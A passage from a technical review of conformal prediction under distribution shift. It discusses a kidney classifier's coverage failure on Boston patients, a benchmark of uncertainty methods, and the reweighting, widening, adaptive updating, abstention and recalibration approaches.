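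The lower share of diseased patients in Boston, which Eniolade lists first among the causes of the failure, can't alone explain the random forest's 21% coverage there. The forest missed only two of the 61 Vellore patients. Even if both were healthy, it covered 91% of healthy patients and all diseased ones, so changing the mix of the two groups could not bring coverage below 91%. The scores within at least one group must therefore have changed.

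The inputs are a more likely cause. Seven of them carried no information about individual Boston patients, and others may have had a different meaning. The Indian records contain blood urea, while the Boston records contain blood urea nitrogen, which is about half as large for the same blood sample. Eniolade mentions no conversion. The classifiers ranked Boston patients at or near chance level, even though the Boston label came from an equation based on creatinine, which was one of the classifiers' inputs.

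### Density models under new conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared corrected and uncorrected models on seven engineering datasets at the 95% level. The hard test used conditions absent from training, such as concrete older than any training specimen or an air sensor's first winter.

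| Method | Coverage, training conditions | Coverage, new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks that each predict a bell curve | 96% | 60% |
| Boosted trees that predict a bell curve (NGBoost) | 88% | 40% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 48% |
| Conformal prediction on a Gaussian process | 96% | 75% |

The first two methods are density models. The first averages five networks, each a one-component MDN. Averaging gave some protection because the networks' predictions differed more where they were wrong, but the increase was too small for full protection. The Gaussian processes did best because their uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, but their intervals averaged more than half the length of the whole range of outcomes.

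In one dataset, the models were trained to predict heating load on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%. Tree-based models predict the same value for everything beyond their training range. Conformalized quantile regression, which used such a model, predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average when the true average was 25.4, and its intervals covered 4% of outcomes. NGBoost's intervals covered 2%. Calibration was based on the typical size of the errors where the predictions were good.

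Exchangeability can fail even when conditions stay the same. Lawal and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to another dataset, which contains many readings from each jet engine. The intervals covered 90% of readings from unseen engines when calibrated on readings from engines that the model had also trained on, and 96% when calibrated on engines kept out of training.

### Reweighting when only the inputs change

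Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where the numerator and denominator are the densities of the inputs in the two populations. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the calibration cases with scores up to that point hold a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the new case's own weight. If that weight is more than a share $\alpha$ of the total, no finite cut-off is large enough, and the interval is infinite.

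In the example with a steady and a variable half, constant-length intervals of ±3.85 cover 90% overall. If 90% of the new cases come from the variable half, coverage falls to 82%. Reweighting counts each variable calibration case nine times as much as a steady one, which widens the intervals to ±4.78 and restores 90% coverage.

*KMM-CP* (2026) states that the guarantee requires the distribution of outcomes at any given input to stay the same and the new inputs to fall within the range of the calibration inputs. It also requires the exact weights, which users usually have to estimate. In simulations with known weights or good estimates, reweighting can work well. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) reports that reweighting restored marginal coverage in simulations, including for a method that uses Engression, a generative network, to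 estimate the conditional distribution.

The method is weaker when the populations overlap little. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that it can fail badly if the density ratio has no upper limit or has to be learned. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage. On six of the datasets in the engineering benchmark, reweighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% under a mild change, counting only finite intervals. Under the hard change, it gave infinite intervals for 85% of cases. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

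Reweighting would not have fixed the kidney classifiers. Some inputs were missing, and the Boston label had a different definition, so the probability of the disease at a given input had probably changed too.

### Widening for a bounded change

If the change is limited in size, a larger cut-off can allow for the worst case. If the new population's scores are like the old ones but with each moved by up to $r$, a cut-off of $q+r$ has at least the nominal coverage, because any score that was below $q$ is still below $q+r$. If up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved to different scores, coverage falls by at most $\varepsilon$, and calibrating at $1-\alpha+\varepsilon$ makes up for the loss. For a 90% interval, this stops being useful at $\varepsilon=10\%$, where the required level reaches 100%.

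*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines widening with a diffusion model. A simulated vehicle must avoid two other moving agents whose behaviour changes between environments. The diffusion model learns how prediction errors depend on the agents' average sideways speed, which the vehicle can observe, and generates new calibration scores for that speed. The method then adds a margin to account for the difference between generated and real scores.

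With the margin, coverage stayed at the 90% target in all ten test environments. Collisions occurred without it when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, even with generated scores. The guarantee requires a large enough margin, and estimating that margin takes data from the new environment or similar ones. Half of the test environments had supplied training data for the diffusion model, and most of the others lay between those.

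Xu and colleagues assume that the new population is an unknown mixture of sources for which data already exist. A cautious approach is to choose a cut-off that covers at least 90% in every source, and therefore in any mixture of them. They instead train a normalizing flow to map data from the sources back to the calibration distribution, form the prediction set there, and transform it back. On nine datasets, including hospital records, this brought coverage close to 90% and made it more even than the alternatives did. Some error remained because the learned mapping is not exact. The kidney data come from a single Indian hospital, so there is no set of sources whose mixture could plausibly represent Boston.

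### Updating the cut-off as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the level after each outcome. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate used to set the interval at step $t$, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if that interval missed and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower.

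The rule works without exchangeability. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so it falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

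for any $\alpha$ up to one half. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the rule to a learned model of an environment, notes that the result puts no constraints on the distribution of the data. For a 90% target and $\gamma=0.01$, the bound is 9 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.9 points after 10,000. After 97 patients it is 94 points, which is almost no guarantee.

*SPLICE* (Zinflou, 2026) applied the rule to a generative model that fills 91-day gaps in electricity-use records. The initial intervals came from 50 sampled trajectories, and the target coverage was 95%. On the dataset with the largest shortfall, coverage was 86.0% with a fixed cut-off and 93.5% with updating. On another dataset, updating reduced coverage from 97.2% to 95.4% and shortened the intervals.

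Zinflou kept $\alpha_t$ between 0.001 and 0.999, which avoids infinite intervals but removes the step that the proof relies on, so the result is empirical. The update also requires the true values, which were available because Zinflou created the gaps artificially. In a real outage, nobody would know them until later, if at all.

The guarantee concerns the long-run average, so intervals can miss often just after a change. Steady coverage can also hide the change from an operator who watches only coverage. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a question-answering test with a language model in which a harmful change in the questions raised the miss rate of a fixed cut-off to 48.6%, against a target of 10%. The updated cut-off kept its miss rate at 10.7% by including nearly nine of the ten possible answers in its sets.

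### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A system can also withhold its interval when an input looks unlike the calibration data. *OmniPilot* (2026) predicts how fast computer clusters will run language models. Its conformal intervals covered none of five cases outside the measured range, but a separate measure of distance from the existing data flagged all five.

This assumes that the change is visible in the inputs. On the air-sensor data, at most 1.6% of the winter cases fell outside the training range on any single input, yet the methods that always gave an interval covered 71% to 92% of outcomes instead of 95%. The model's own uncertainty is also an unreliable signal of novelty. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found that when models predicting molecular properties refused their least certain cases, they mostly removed molecules whose close neighbours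 had varied outcomes. In the kidney study, boosted trees returned an empty set for 51 Boston patients, which one could treat as a refusal, but they were right for only 22 of the other 46.

A controller can avoid unfamiliar inputs instead of refusing them. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. They fit an ellipsoid around the calibration states and let the robot plan only routes that stay inside it. Their coverage guarantee still assumes that the prediction errors made while the robot acts are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

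### Calibrating on the new population

If some labelled cases from the new population are available, calibrating on them recovers the original guarantee. On one dataset in the molecule study, calibrating on molecules with familiar core structures gave less than nominal coverage for molecules with new ones. Calibrating the same model on held-out molecules with new core structures restored nominal coverage.

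The same step would restore average coverage in Boston, but the classifiers would still be poor. Labelling everyone "no disease" covers 76% of the patients, so reaching 90% requires adding "disease" to some of the sets. A classifier that ranks patients no better than chance would have to give at least 58% of them both labels, because it can't identify which sets need the second label.
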